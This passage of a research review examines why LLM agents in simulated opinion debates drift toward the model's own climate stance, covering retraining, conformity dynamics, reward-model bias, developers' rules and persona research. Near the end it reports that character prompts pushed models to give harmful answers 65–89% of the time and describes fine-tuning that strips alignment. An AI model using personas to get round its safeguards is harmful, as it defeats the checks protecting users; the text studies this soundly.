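Claude Opus 5's agents became just as alike without discussion as with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, about four fifths of the convergence happened without discussion, and for GPT-5.6 Sol a little over half. GPT-4.1's agents grew further apart without discussion and converged only with it. A researcher who saw only the results with discussion, in the right-hand column, would have attributed all of the convergence to social influence.

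With committed personas, a larger share of the movement came from discussion. Claude Opus 5's agents moved 0.26 points on average when alone and 0.51 when they talked with other agents. Claude Sonnet 5's agents moved 0.08 and 0.24 points. The more firmly a persona holds its view, the larger the share of any remaining movement that seems to come from other agents.

These figures describe convergence on a policy question, so they cannot show how much of any drift toward climate science comes from the model. The control also removed both reading and writing. Writing a statement every round may itself change an agent's position, and this design would count that change as an effect of the discussion.

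### Changing the model and keeping the personas

A more direct test of the model's influence is to alter the model and see whether the agents' views change too. *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024) reports such a test. Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues chose the four issues on which Republicans and Democrats differed most in a Pew survey: climate change, gun violence, racism and illegal immigration. They generated 40 Republican and 40 Democratic personas and had them debate, often with a third agent that represented the model's own leaning and whose only instruction was "You are an American". All the agents rated the seriousness of the problem from 0 to 10.

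With GPT-3.5, the default agent barely moved and the partisans moved toward it. On climate change it started closer to the Democrats, so the Republicans moved the most. On illegal immigration it favored neither side, and the partisans converged near the middle. The partisans moved the same way when the default agent was absent from the debate. Two Republicans who talked only to each other also became more moderate, as in the worked example above, whereas groups of like-minded people often become more extreme.

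The team then retrained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on 2,000 answers from a Republican agent, 20 to each of 100 general political questions. The personas stayed the same. In a new climate debate, the Republican, Democrat and default agents all gave lower scores than before. All three gave higher scores on illegal immigration, which Republicans tend to see as more serious. Training on a Democratic agent's answers had the opposite effects.

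More intensive retraining had a larger effect. In debates on racism, the default agent's final score fell from 8.4 to 5.1 with the lightest retraining and to 1.9 with the heaviest. The heaviest retraining also lowered the model's score on a standard test of knowledge from 59.0% to 48.6%. Another method, which trained the model to prefer Republican answers to Democratic ones, lowered the final debate score to 0.4 and the test score by only two points.

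This is the strongest evidence that the underlying model determines where the agents end up, because the researchers changed only the model. It also shows that agents drift toward the model's own stance, whether or not it is true. Consensus drift is the case where that stance matches the science. Brockers and colleagues found the same when they trained Mixtral on Telegram messages and its climate attractor moved.

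However, retraining may have changed more than the direction of drift. A model retrained on Republican answers might play a Democrat less convincingly from its first line. The experiment shows that the model matters a great deal, but it does not separate the model's effect on how an agent starts from its effect on how the agent changes during the debate.

### Whether skeptical messages pull the other way

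Sycophancy ought to work against consensus drift whenever the other party is a doubter, and so help a group of simulated deniers hold together.

*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) tested how Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B respond to skeptical users. The study asked the models about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution, and varied only the user's stated attitude, which was neutral, concerned, mildly skeptical or strongly skeptical. Some questions asked about an established fact, and others presented a common myth as the user's own belief.

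On climate, none of the models asserted the consensus less often when the user was skeptical. Llama's rate of phrases asserting it nearly tripled, from 0.066 with a neutral user to 0.185 with a strongly skeptical one. Qwen's rate rose by 0.054 and Mistral's by only 0.002. A concerned user had almost no effect on any of them, so the models were responding specifically to doubt. Since a count of phrases might reflect style alone, Cheon also had a judge compare pairs of Llama's answers. The judge found the answer to the skeptic more assertive in 63.6% of pairs.

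Mistral may have stayed the same because its internal activity hardly reflected the skepticism in the prompts. Cheon trained simple classifiers to tell, from a model's internal activity, whether a prompt was neutral or strongly skeptical. The classifiers were right every time for Llama and Qwen but only 72% of the time for Mistral.

In conversations that grew more skeptical over five turns and ended in open conspiracy theories, Llama's overall assertiveness barely changed (2.63 to 2.54), because its statements of fact weakened by 0.38 points while its rebuttals of myths strengthened by 0.50. Qwen became less assertive by 0.22 overall, and Mistral, which had not reacted to a single skeptical message, became more assertive by 0.17. The direction of these changes is more informative than their size because the test used few questions. The subject also matters, since Llama's rebuttals of vaccine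 myths became slightly weaker even after a single skeptical message.

Cheon's small models were answering a user, and nobody had asked them to doubt anything, so their situation differs from that of an agent playing a skeptic. The finding still bears on simulations, because the program usually puts another agent's message where a user's message would go. A denier's post could then prompt the agent reading it to restate the science, so posts defending denial could move the group away from it.

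The fitted equation provides some evidence against this. If Llama reacted to deniers that way while playing a role, its interaction strength on climate should be negative. Brockers and colleagues found a small positive one, so Llama's agents moved slightly toward their partners. An instruction to play a person may suppress the reaction, or the term for topic bias may hide it. Showing the same skeptical messages to the model with and without a persona could settle the question.

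### From a slight leaning to a locked-in group

Interaction between two agents doesn't change the average opinion. In larger groups it can, because agents may follow a majority out of proportion to its size. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured this effect with nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, including climate skeptic against climate believer. Each agent, which had no persona or memory, saw a list of the other agents' current choices and picked one of the two opinions.

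Let m be the group's balance, which is +1 if everyone chooses opinion A, −1 if everyone chooses B, and 0 if the group is evenly split. For almost all models and topics, the probability of an agent choosing A fitted the curve

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(c(m + h))],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to +1. The number c measures conformity and h the model's own leaning toward A. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with its neighbors and with an outside field.

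Two invented cases, both with c = 2, show how the two forces combine in a large group.

| Leaning h | Chance of choosing A in an evenly split group | Outcome from an even split | Outcome if everyone starts at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 69% | 99% choose A | 94% still choose B |
| 0.5 | 88% | Nearly all choose A | Nearly all choose A |

In the upper row, a leaning of 69% becomes near unanimity. The first few agents to choose A make A look popular, which makes the next agent more likely to choose it, and so on. The same conformity can also trap the group on the other side. When everyone else chooses B, an agent with h = 0.2 picks A only about 4% of the time, too rarely to start a movement. A stronger leaning escapes the trap. The dividing line is

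h_c = √(1 − 1/c) − (1/c) · artanh √(1 − 1/c),

which is 0.27 when c is 2. De Marzo and colleagues checked the formula by starting groups with 95% of agents on the side the model disfavored. It correctly separated the topics on which groups stayed there from those on which they returned.

Of the topics the team followed in detail, the closest to climate was renewable energy versus fossil fuels. Groups of 50 agents run by Google's Gemma 3 27B always ended up favoring renewable energy, even when a large majority started out favoring fossil fuels. When the team added 225 agents that never changed their support for non-renewable energy, the group came to support it too, but returned to favoring renewable energy once those agents were gone. For more than 60% of the topics tested with Gemma, however, a large enough majority can hold a group against the model's leaning.

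This may be why two dissenters were enough to change the outcome for the ChatGPT agents who rejected the theory that warming is real. The others may have kept their position only because no one disagreed. The comparison is loose, because those agents read one tweet at a time and never saw a count of opinions.

Other work confirms that a group's position can differ from its members' individual positions. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), agents had to agree on one of two words. Interaction could strengthen a preference they already had, create one where they had none, or lead them to agree on the word they initially disfavored. Groups of 24 Llama agents settled on the same word almost every time, while the effects in GPT groups were mild.

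Randomness in the agents' answers also affects whether a group develops a shared bias. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, varied the sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks something other than its most probable answer. At low temperatures, groups settled on a shared bias within one or two rounds. At higher temperatures, enough agents departed from the group's answer by chance to prevent this. In Okawa's equation, a group starts to amplify small leanings when λz/T exceeds about 1, where λ is conformity, z is the number of other agents each one observes, and T is the temperature. Showing each agent fewer of the others' answers therefore has a similar effect to raising the temperature.

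Mixing different models in one group also helps. Copies of one model respond to a small majority in the same way, so the group shifts all at once. Different models give way at different points, and some lean in the other direction, so the group's average response is more gradual. Okawa tested trios of agents on choices with no right answer, while artificially pushing them toward one option or the other. The final balance ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 in trios of identical models and from −0.5 to 0.2 in a trio of GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek.

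Mixing different models in a group helps less on climate change. Mixing weakens a shared bias most when the models lean in different directions, and the default climate stances that Brockers and colleagues measured all lie between 1.69 and 2.00, except that of the retrained Mixtral. A group of such models might take longer to lock in, but it would still move toward the same side. Adding a model such as Grok 4.1 Fast, whose pull on this topic is close to zero, should slow the drift more than adding several that share the same strong pull.

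## What pretraining text and truthfulness training contribute

*Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, by Brockers and colleagues, studies paired agents whose original models came from five companies. Without a persona, every model except the retrained Mixtral came close to full agreement that climate change is an important issue to address. The same models disagreed on other topics. GPT-4o-mini scored +1.00 and Grok 4.1 Fast −1.00 on whether social media is good for society, and they scored +1.00 and −0.89 on whether AI is dangerous.

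The climate stance therefore probably comes from something the companies share. It could be their pretraining text, the ratings that shape answers afterwards, or the written rules they train their models to follow. Developers publish little about their training data, so most of the evidence is indirect.

### How unprompted answers compare with public opinion

*AI and Climate Change Discourse* (Locatelli, Dutenhefner and colleagues, 2025) measured how far eight models' own answers are from the public's. It used the Peoples' Climate Vote 2024, a telephone survey of 73,765 people in 77 countries by the United Nations Development Programme and the University of Oxford. The researchers gave the models no persona, required a single-letter answer to each question, and recorded the probability of each letter.

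To compare two sets of answers, the team used the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 when the sets match and 1 when they don't overlap at all. If p stands for people's shares, q for the model's probabilities and m for the average of the two, the distance is

√[½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)].

A large distance can mean that a model favors an unusual answer, or that it gives one answer where people give several. For example, if 60% of people answer "yes" and 40% "no", a model that assigns all its probability to "yes" is at a distance of 0.49, even though "yes" is the majority answer. The typical model was 0.34 away from the country it most resembled, while the typical distance between similar countries was 0.13.

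Factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers rise and fall together, showed the direction of the gap more clearly. It produced three scores for each model and country, with lower scores meaning more concern.

| Model | Future action | Present action | Daily life |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.91 | 4.18 | 4.05 |
| GPT-4o | 4.84 | 5.63 | 4.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.88 | 6.42 | 4.44 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 5.06 | 3.99 | 5.19 |
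| Grok-2 | 4.77 | 7.73 | 5.87 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 4.99 | 4.82 | 6.03 |
| Ministral 8B | 5.38 | 6.84 | 6.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.12 | 7.10 | 8.53 |

Most of the models expressed more concern than people in most countries about future action and effects on daily life. Their scores on present action were scattered. That factor covers questions about how the respondent's own country is handling climate change, and the answers are hard to interpret when they come from a model, which has no country.

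Llama-3.1-8B is the exception, as its answers show less concern about daily life than those from most countries. Yet the same model scored the maximum 2.00 on the importance of climate change in the study by Brockers and colleagues. A model's answers can show the strongest possible agreement with a general statement about climate but little worry on specific questions. One item is therefore not enough to establish a model's default stance, and a researcher should measure it with the same questions the simulation will use.

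The survey gives only indirect evidence about acceptance of the science because it did not focus on whether humans are causing the warming. Locatelli and colleagues suggest that the extra concern may come from any of several stages of training, without settling on one.

### What the training text could teach

A base model has no single opinion on climate, because it learns to continue every kind of text. Its answer depends on what sort of document it seems to be continuing. If A is an answer that accepts the science and k a kind of document,

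P(A | prompt) = Σ P(A | k) · P(k | prompt), summed over all kinds.

In an example with invented figures, a bare question about climate leads the model to continue as a reference work 70% of the time and as a blog post 30% of the time. Reference works agree with the science in 95% of cases and blog posts in 50%, so the model's answer agrees with it 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5 ≈ 82% of the time.

Developers usually filter web text for quality before training. If a filter removes two thirds of the blog posts and none of the reference works, reference works become 87.5% of the mix and blog posts 12.5%, and acceptance rises to 89%. A filter can have this effect without a rule about climate if it keeps more of the kinds of writing in which acceptance is common.

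This is a plausible guess about real models. The scientific literature is close to unanimous, but contrarian text is also plentiful, as Coan and colleagues' collection from think tanks and blogs shows. The effect depends on the mix left after filtering, which outsiders cannot measure for most commercial models.

The direct test would compare how a base model and the instruction-tuned model made from it answer the same climate questions. None of the three main studies did this. Chuang and colleagues, Locatelli and colleagues, and Brockers and colleagues all used post-trained models.

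There is a little evidence about politics in general. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which base models leaned further right than post-trained models. If that held for climate, post-training would explain more of the stance than pretraining does. But a lean averaged over many political topics is a poor guide to any one of them. A model could favor lower taxes and still attribute warming to human activity.

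Brockers and colleagues provide better evidence that text can set a model's climate stance without any ratings. They retrained Mixtral on Telegram messages to make five versions, one for each point on the opinion scale, with 725 messages for each. They adjusted only 0.25% of the model's parameters and kept the versions from step 150, which at eight messages per step is fewer than two passes through the data. Even so, the version trained on strong disagreement acquired a negative attractor for agents told to disagree strongly, which no other model in the comparison had.

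This is direct evidence that a modest amount of one-sided writing, used late in a model's training as replies to a user, can overcome whatever the model learned before. It doesn't show how the original stance arose, since the pretraining text was vastly larger and contained both sides.

Locatelli and colleagues offer a pretraining explanation for a related failure. When they told models to answer as a typical citizen of a given country, GPT-4o's answers often moved closer to that country's real answers, though not for Pakistan. Llama-3.1-8B's answers did not move closer for several African, Middle Eastern and South Asian countries. The researchers suggest that this may be partly because only around 8% of Llama's training data is multilingual and partly because the model is small, but they didn't test either explanation.

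### What reward models prefer

In learning from ratings, people don't have to judge every answer. Developers can train a reward model, which gives each text a score, and then adjust the chatbot to produce higher-scoring answers. The reward model learns from pairs of texts in which one is better. By the usual formula, the probability that text A beats text B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

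where r is the score. A lead of one point means that A wins 73% of the time.

Many rating datasets reward helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness together, so it is hard to tell which affects a model's opinions. Fulay and colleagues tried to isolate truthfulness. They trained three sizes of the Pythia base model separately on four collections of true and false statements: Wikipedia facts, school science, questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, and simple facts generated by other models. This gave 12 combinations of model and dataset. For comparison, they examined three reward models that other developers had trained on ordinary human preferences.

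All of these reward models scored 13,855 pairs of political statements written by GPT-3.5. Each pair had one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. The three ordinary reward models all scored the left-leaning statements higher on average, as did 11 of the 12 truthfulness-trained combinations.

The lean varies by topic. Fulay and colleagues report a baseline lean for each group of reward models and an additional lean for each topic, and the table shows the sum of the two. Negative numbers mean that left-leaning statements score higher.

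| Topic | Ordinary reward models | Truthfulness-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Animal rights | −1.36 | −0.01 |
| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Labor unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

If the two groups of reward models score on roughly comparable scales, a typical left-leaning climate statement would score higher than its right-leaning counterpart about 80% of the time in the ordinary models and 52% of the time in the truthfulness-trained ones. The scales may differ, so it is safer to compare topics within each group. Climate has the strongest lean of the 15 listed topics in the ordinary models. In the truthfulness-trained models, its additional lean is −0.016, too small to distinguish from zero, and the lean on labor unions is more than three times as large.

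That result is some evidence against the idea that training on truth makes models accept climate science. If it did, climate should stand out most in the reward models trained only on truth, and labor unions, which are largely a matter of values and interests, should not. In the ordinary reward models, animal rights stands out as much as climate, so the people who rated the training examples may have rewarded their own values as well as accuracy.

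Two features of the design limit this conclusion. First, the team removed the political content it found in the truthfulness data before training, including 35 climate examples in the science collection. The experiment therefore tests whether learning to prefer truth in general extends to climate, and it provides little evidence about what happens when a developer trains directly on correct climate answers. Second, the political pairs are partisan statements, and a climate pair may differ over policy rather than facts.

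The lean that remained after this cleaning probably comes partly from pretraining. Fulay and colleagues suggest that models may have learned in pretraining which issues are political. They also considered whether the style of the statements was responsible, for example if words like "not" were more common in both false and right-leaning statements. A simple model that could learn only short word sequences reproduced the lean for the generated facts but not consistently for the other three collections.

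The evidence that ordinary ratings favor left-leaning climate statements is direct for reward models but indirect for finished chatbots, because chatbots also learn from written examples and commercial developers may use quite different ratings.

### Refuting falsehoods and affirming truths

Agents in the 2023 ChatGPT experiment rejected false theories more firmly than they accepted true ones. Chuang and colleagues ruled out a scoring error and speculated that pretraining or later training had focused more on getting the model to refute false claims than on getting it to endorse true ones.

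Brockers and colleagues measured the models' default stances on both a positive and a negated form of each statement, which allows a rough test. The table averages three topics with a settled answer: climate change, vaccination and the shape of the Earth. The maximum in each column is 2.

| Model | Agreement with the true statement | Disagreement with the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.00 | 2.00 |
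| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.99 | 1.84 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.63 | 2.00 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1.58 | 1.67 |
| Mixtral retrained to remove alignment | 1.00 | 1.83 |

Grok fits the suggestion and Llama goes slightly the other way. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen score the maximum in both columns, so the test can't detect a difference in them. The Mixtral model whose developers tried to remove its alignment has by far the largest gap, which is the opposite of what we would expect if alignment training were the cause.

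Wording explains part of Grok's gap. On climate and vaccination, the false statement contains "not". Grok also strongly rejected the statements that pizza is *not* better than sushi and that Bach is *not* a greater composer than Stravinsky (both −2.00), although it was neutral on whether Bach is greater. These are matters of taste, so Grok appears to reject statements because they are negated. On the shape of the Earth, the true statement contains "not", and every model except the retrained Mixtral rejects the false statement about as strongly as it accepts the true one.

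Dhayalkar's tests of small models support the same conclusion, since Llama-3.1-8B gained more confidence in true claims than it lost in false ones. The suggestion may still hold for GPT-3.5, the model that prompted it. But there is little evidence that training generally has this effect, and the negated wording of some false theories is at least as good an explanation.

### What developers' written rules ask for

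Some developers publish the behavior they train toward, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec. The first version, published in 2024, included the defaults "Assume an objective point of view" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. On a settled question, an objective answer follows the evidence, since giving both sides equal weight would be false balance. A model trained to be objective in this sense would state the climate consensus by default, but probably wouldn't take a position on a carbon tax.

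A default is different from a prohibition. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sorts instructions into five levels of authority:

1. Root rules, which nobody can override.
2. System rules, which only OpenAI can change.
3. Instructions from developers who build on the model.
4. Instructions from users.
5. Guidelines, which the context can override without anyone saying so.

The document gives the example of a request to speak like a realistic pirate, which implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. A request to speak like a realistic climate doubter works in much the same way. The researcher's instruction would override any default about an objective point of view, unless that default were a root or system rule. Root rules mostly concern catastrophic risks, physical harm, lawbreaking and attempts to subvert the order of authority, and playing a doubter in a closed simulation involves none of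 these. A model might hesitate if asked for thousands of persuasive denialist posts, because OpenAI also rules out large-scale manipulation, but that concern is about deceiving real people.

Chuang and colleagues put the persona in the system message, where a developer's instructions normally go, and the tweets in user messages. Under the Spec, quoted text has no authority of its own, so a tweet about melting ice is something for the character to react to and gives the model no reason to drop the character. Asking the agent for its "honest belief" is more ambiguous, because the model could take the question as addressed to the character or to itself.

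OpenAI replaced this version on October 29, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency now mean being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. This covers claims the assistant makes on its own behalf. A line such as "I don't trust those scientists" deceives nobody when a researcher has asked for a fictional doubter and knows a model wrote it.

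The new version also puts more weight on the purpose behind an instruction. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the change, OpenAI asks models to use good judgment where instructions don't cover something. Persona prompts usually don't specify how easily the person changes their mind. A model guided by the purpose of the simulation would make a committed doubter as stubborn as a real one.

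Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged. One new root rule tells the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real even if someone describes the task as a simulation. The rule concerns actions that affect the world, and a simulated opinion that stays in a researcher's records has no such effects. An earlier update had already committed OpenAI to letting people "explore, debate, and create without arbitrary restrictions" (OpenAI, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*).

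Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models as relying more on character and virtue than on rules of action. Values learned as part of a model's character might be harder to set aside for a role than a default with an explicit override. This is a guess, and testing it would require comparing models trained in the two ways.

A developer's written rules describe how it wants its models to behave, which is only indirect evidence of how they do behave. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its production models did not yet fully reflect the Spec. The ChatGPT experiment also took place before OpenAI published the first version, so the published rules cannot explain the experiment's results. If a current OpenAI model abandons a climate doubter's role in a similar simulation, the more likely explanation is that training has not fully taught it to distinguish its own claims from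 a character's.

### A Mixtral with its alignment removed

If post-training created the climate stance, removing its effects should remove the stance. DolphinMixtral, the retrained Mixtral in Brockers and colleagues' study, comes close to testing this. Its developers fine-tuned Mixtral on data they had filtered to remove alignment, so that the model would express a wider range of opinions.

Without a persona, DolphinMixtral still agreed that climate change is important (1.00) and disagreed more strongly with the negated statement (−1.90). Its attractor in discussions was fairly near that default stance and clearly below the ordinary Mixtral's, as the two estimates' uncertainty ranges do not overlap.

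| Topic | Ordinary Mixtral's attractor | DolphinMixtral's attractor | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change is important | 1.88 | 1.26 | 67% |
| Vaccination is necessary | 1.99 | 0.86 | 43% |
| The Earth is flat | −1.96 | −0.69 | 35% |

On climate, DolphinMixtral retained two thirds of the distance from neutral, more than on the other two settled topics. The pull also weakened about four times more slowly over the discussion than in the ordinary Mixtral. A simulated denier run on DolphinMixtral would still tend to end up concerned about climate change, though less strongly.

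The figures don't justify attributing the part that survived to pretraining and the part that disappeared to alignment. DolphinMixtral is not a base model but has been through its own fine-tuning, and filtered training data can still contain many sensible answers about climate. A weaker attractor also doesn't necessarily mean weaker knowledge. DolphinMixtral's attractor on the flat Earth is only −0.69, yet when asked directly, without a persona, it rejects the claim at −1.92. The model also has a persistent tendency to agree with statements, which makes its discussions harder to interpret.

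The comparison does show that a model can lean toward concern about climate without standard alignment training. This is indirect evidence that pretraining, or ordinary instruction tuning, supplies a good part of the stance. Someone building a simulation therefore can't assume that a model advertised as uncensored is neutral.

### Grok and the developer's choice

A company can change its model's climate stance, as the retraining of Mixtral on Telegram messages shows. xAI's Grok answers differently from GPT-4o-mini on several contested topics, including social media and the dangers of AI.

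On climate, Grok 4.1 Fast is close to the other models. Its default score of 1.88 corresponds to an 88% chance of answering "strongly agree" and a 12% chance of "agree". It always rejected the statement that climate change is not important. When Brockers and colleagues accessed the model in December 2025, xAI's choices had not produced a model that dismisses climate change.

The older Grok-2 shows a less uniform pattern, which a single label such as "skeptical" or "alarmed" would misdescribe. In Locatelli and colleagues' comparison, it expressed more concern about future action than the other seven models but had the least favorable score on present action. The two studies used different questions, so they cannot show whether xAI's later training moved Grok in either direction.

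Grok 4.1 Fast's default stance also had little effect on its simulated deniers in discussion. A developer may therefore be able to give a model the usual climate stance without that stance carrying over to the personas it simulates.

A developer can also change how a model behaves without retraining it, by adding hidden instructions to every conversation in its own app, and it can revise those instructions overnight. Both studies used Grok through xAI's programming interface, so their results may not match what users of the Grok app see.

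## Why a persona does not replace the model's own stance

Grok 4.1 Fast can play a climate denier without drifting toward its default stance, but several other models cannot. Their drift has two main explanations. One is that an instruction-tuned model is always playing an assistant, so a simulated skeptic is that assistant imitating a skeptic. The other is that post-training makes a model's answers less varied, so it expresses less common opinions less often, whichever person it is playing. Most existing experiments are consistent with both explanations.

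### An assistant playing a skeptic

The first explanation starts from *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published through Anthropic, which compares a language model to an author. Pretraining teaches the model to write as all sorts of people, and post-training then develops one character in detail, the Assistant, whose lines are the chatbot's replies.

The formal statement of the persona selection model treats each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is. If c is a possible character and the training data are requests x with answers y,

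P(c | training) ∝ P(c) × Π P(y | x, c), multiplied over all examples.

Suppose a model starts with equal odds on a careful expert and a contrarian, and the expert is twice as likely as the contrarian to give each training answer. After five answers, the odds are 32 to 1 (2⁵) in favor of the expert.

Training a model to show one trait of a character can also give it that character's beliefs. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, researchers trained a model to use archaic bird names, and it began to answer unrelated questions as if it lived in the 19th century, saying, for instance, that the United States has 38 states. By the same logic, training a model to be careful and accurate could produce an Assistant who accepts climate science, even if no example mentioned climate, though this is only an inference from their account.

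Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Emulate or Estimate?* that a model told to answer as a Republican may be performing "second-order simulation", in which the Assistant plays the Republican. If so, every simulated person would share the Assistant's knowledge and manners.

Some transcripts read as if the model were mixing the persona's views with its own. Llama's anti-vaccination monologue included a disclaimer about conversational AI, and ChatGPT, playing a conspiracy believer, praised the scientific consensus. Marks and colleagues describe a similar contradiction outside role-play, when Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that 3 + 5 = 8 is incorrect and then that it is correct. They suspect the model was trying to combine conflicting beliefs about its character, like an actor given inconsistent stage directions.

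A second version of the explanation does not require an actor behind the role. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a person flips a coin to choose between a harmless probability problem and a request for help poisoning a city's water. The text stopped just before the result, in the middle of the person's sentence, so Claude was continuing the person's words rather than speaking as the Assistant. It completed the sentence with the side that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and with the other side 1% of the time. The effect appeared across 50 versions of the test, while the base model behind Claude typically gave the two sides about equal odds.

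One possible reason is what Marks and colleagues call "persona leakage", in which training on the Assistant's lines makes its traits more likely in everything the model writes. They give two other possible reasons and do not choose among them. The test measured the odds of a coin toss. Attributing the result to a character's preferences is an interpretation, and extending it to a simulated skeptic's opinions is a further guess.

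### What researchers have found inside models

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the Assistant persona in three open models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally for each token. The models answered 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from lawyer to ghost, and also as themselves. The team averaged the activations for each role into one point, then found the directions along which these points differed most.

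In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical or dramatic characters to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. With the two most extreme roles at 0 and 1, the ordinary Assistant was 0.03 from the professional end, compared with 0.27 or more from the nearest end on each of the next nine directions. Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the Assistant's average activation minus the average for the other roles.

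To test whether this direction affects behavior, the researchers added a multiple of it to the model's activations while it was writing, a technique called steering. Without steering, models given professional roles often kept their own identity. When Qwen 3 32B was told to be an economist and asked where it came from, it named the Alibaba laboratory that developed it. When steered away from the Assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. With stronger steering, the models tended to produce mystical or theatrical prose.

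This is good evidence that the Assistant can persist underneath a role. But the questions, such as "What is your name?", tested only identity. A model could give the role's name while its opinions still came from the Assistant, or the reverse.

Other results in the same study suggest that a persona can displace the Assistant rather easily. When Lu and colleagues prompted models to play a character willing to help with something harmful, the models gave harmful answers 65 to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5 to 4.5% for the same questions without a character. If a role can override values that developers deliberately train for, it should be able to override a view on climate.

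The models also stayed close to the Assistant when users asked for help with code or editing, and moved away from it in conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI. Their position depended mostly on the latest message and much less on their earlier position. A simulated debate full of temperature records may resemble technical help more than an angry exchange about elites does, and if so, it would return the model to the Assistant sooner. No one appears to have tested this.

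Lu and colleagues also found the axis in base models, where steering toward the Assistant end made the models write more often as therapists and consultants. Post-training seems to build the Assistant partly from helpful people already in the pretraining text.

An experiment on simulated chatbot users shows how a model can keep the Assistant's manner while playing a role. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, had Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on 720 real conversations, once from the user's side and once from the assistant's. They used the difference between the average activations for the two sides as a direction for "user". This direction pointed away from most of the assistant-like traits they measured, especially being accommodating, rational and cooperative.

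The model then played a confused student in a math lesson. The table shows how often each behavior appeared in messages from real and simulated students.

| Behavior | Real students | No steering | Strongest steering toward "user" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 33.7% | 39.4% | 57.2% |
| Misunderstanding | 21.5% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| Mistake | 9.7% | 12.7% | 24.7% |
| Clarification question | 37.1% | 75.1% | 73.2% |

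Without steering, the simulated student asked twice as many clarifying questions as a real one and hardly ever misunderstood anything. Steering restored the misunderstandings but produced too much doubt and too many mistakes. It also made individual students less distinct. When a judge ranked four versions of each conversation by how clearly they expressed the student's assigned habits, the most strongly steered version came last 39% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. Moving a model away from the Assistant therefore produces a more typical user, but not necessarily the person described in the prompt.

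Jeong and colleagues also found that activation along the "user" direction weakened as conversations went on. If a skeptic's role weakens in the same way, the problem would be worse in a long simulation than in a single survey question. Their tests covered style and behavior, though, not opinions.

### Characters that conflict with the assistant's values

If the Assistant persona persists when a model plays a role, the model should play characters worse when they conflict with the Assistant's values. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. Another language model scored the role-play, starting from 5 and deducting points for lines that were out of character. Average scores fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains.

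The biggest drop came at the step to selfish characters, before the step to outright malicious ones. Among villains, hypocritical and deceitful characters lost the most points. The failures were not all a matter of making villains nicer. In a scene between two scheming rulers, Claude Opus 4.1 turned a contest of manipulation into a shouting match with physical threats. Subtle manipulation may be harder to write than courage. Villains described as loyal also lost more points on average than those described as cruel (3.74 against 3.33). Yi and colleagues did not test base models, so they cannot show that post-training caused the decline.

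Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, come closer to isolating the cause. They tested five open models on 211 characters and found that all five played immoral characters worse than moral ones. Performance differed little between famous and invented characters. When the team rewrote moral profiles as immoral ones, scores in multi-character scenes fell by about 20 points, while rewriting immoral profiles as moral ones raised scores by only 2 to 3 points.

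Jun and colleagues also compared a model after instruction tuning with the same model after the next stage of alignment. The gap between moral and immoral characters grew from 4.53 to 7.63 points. Overall scores rose for both groups, but the part of the score that measures faithfulness to the character fell from 13.44 to 7.01 for immoral characters, while rising slightly for moral ones, from 15.88 to 16.67. Since a gap already existed after instruction tuning, finding where it began would require a comparison with the base model.

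People who doubt climate findings may be kind and honest but wrong, rather than villains. The closest data come from *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that compares models' predictions with real people's answers in 20 datasets. Even the five best models were very bad at predicting answers about conspiracy beliefs and Machiavellianism, often worse than a guess that gives every answer an equal share. Hu and colleagues suggest that alignment inhibits such views. However, the models were just as bad at predicting which jokes people find funny, where no obvious value is at stake, and GPT-4.1 did unusually well on a scale of right-wing authoritarianism.

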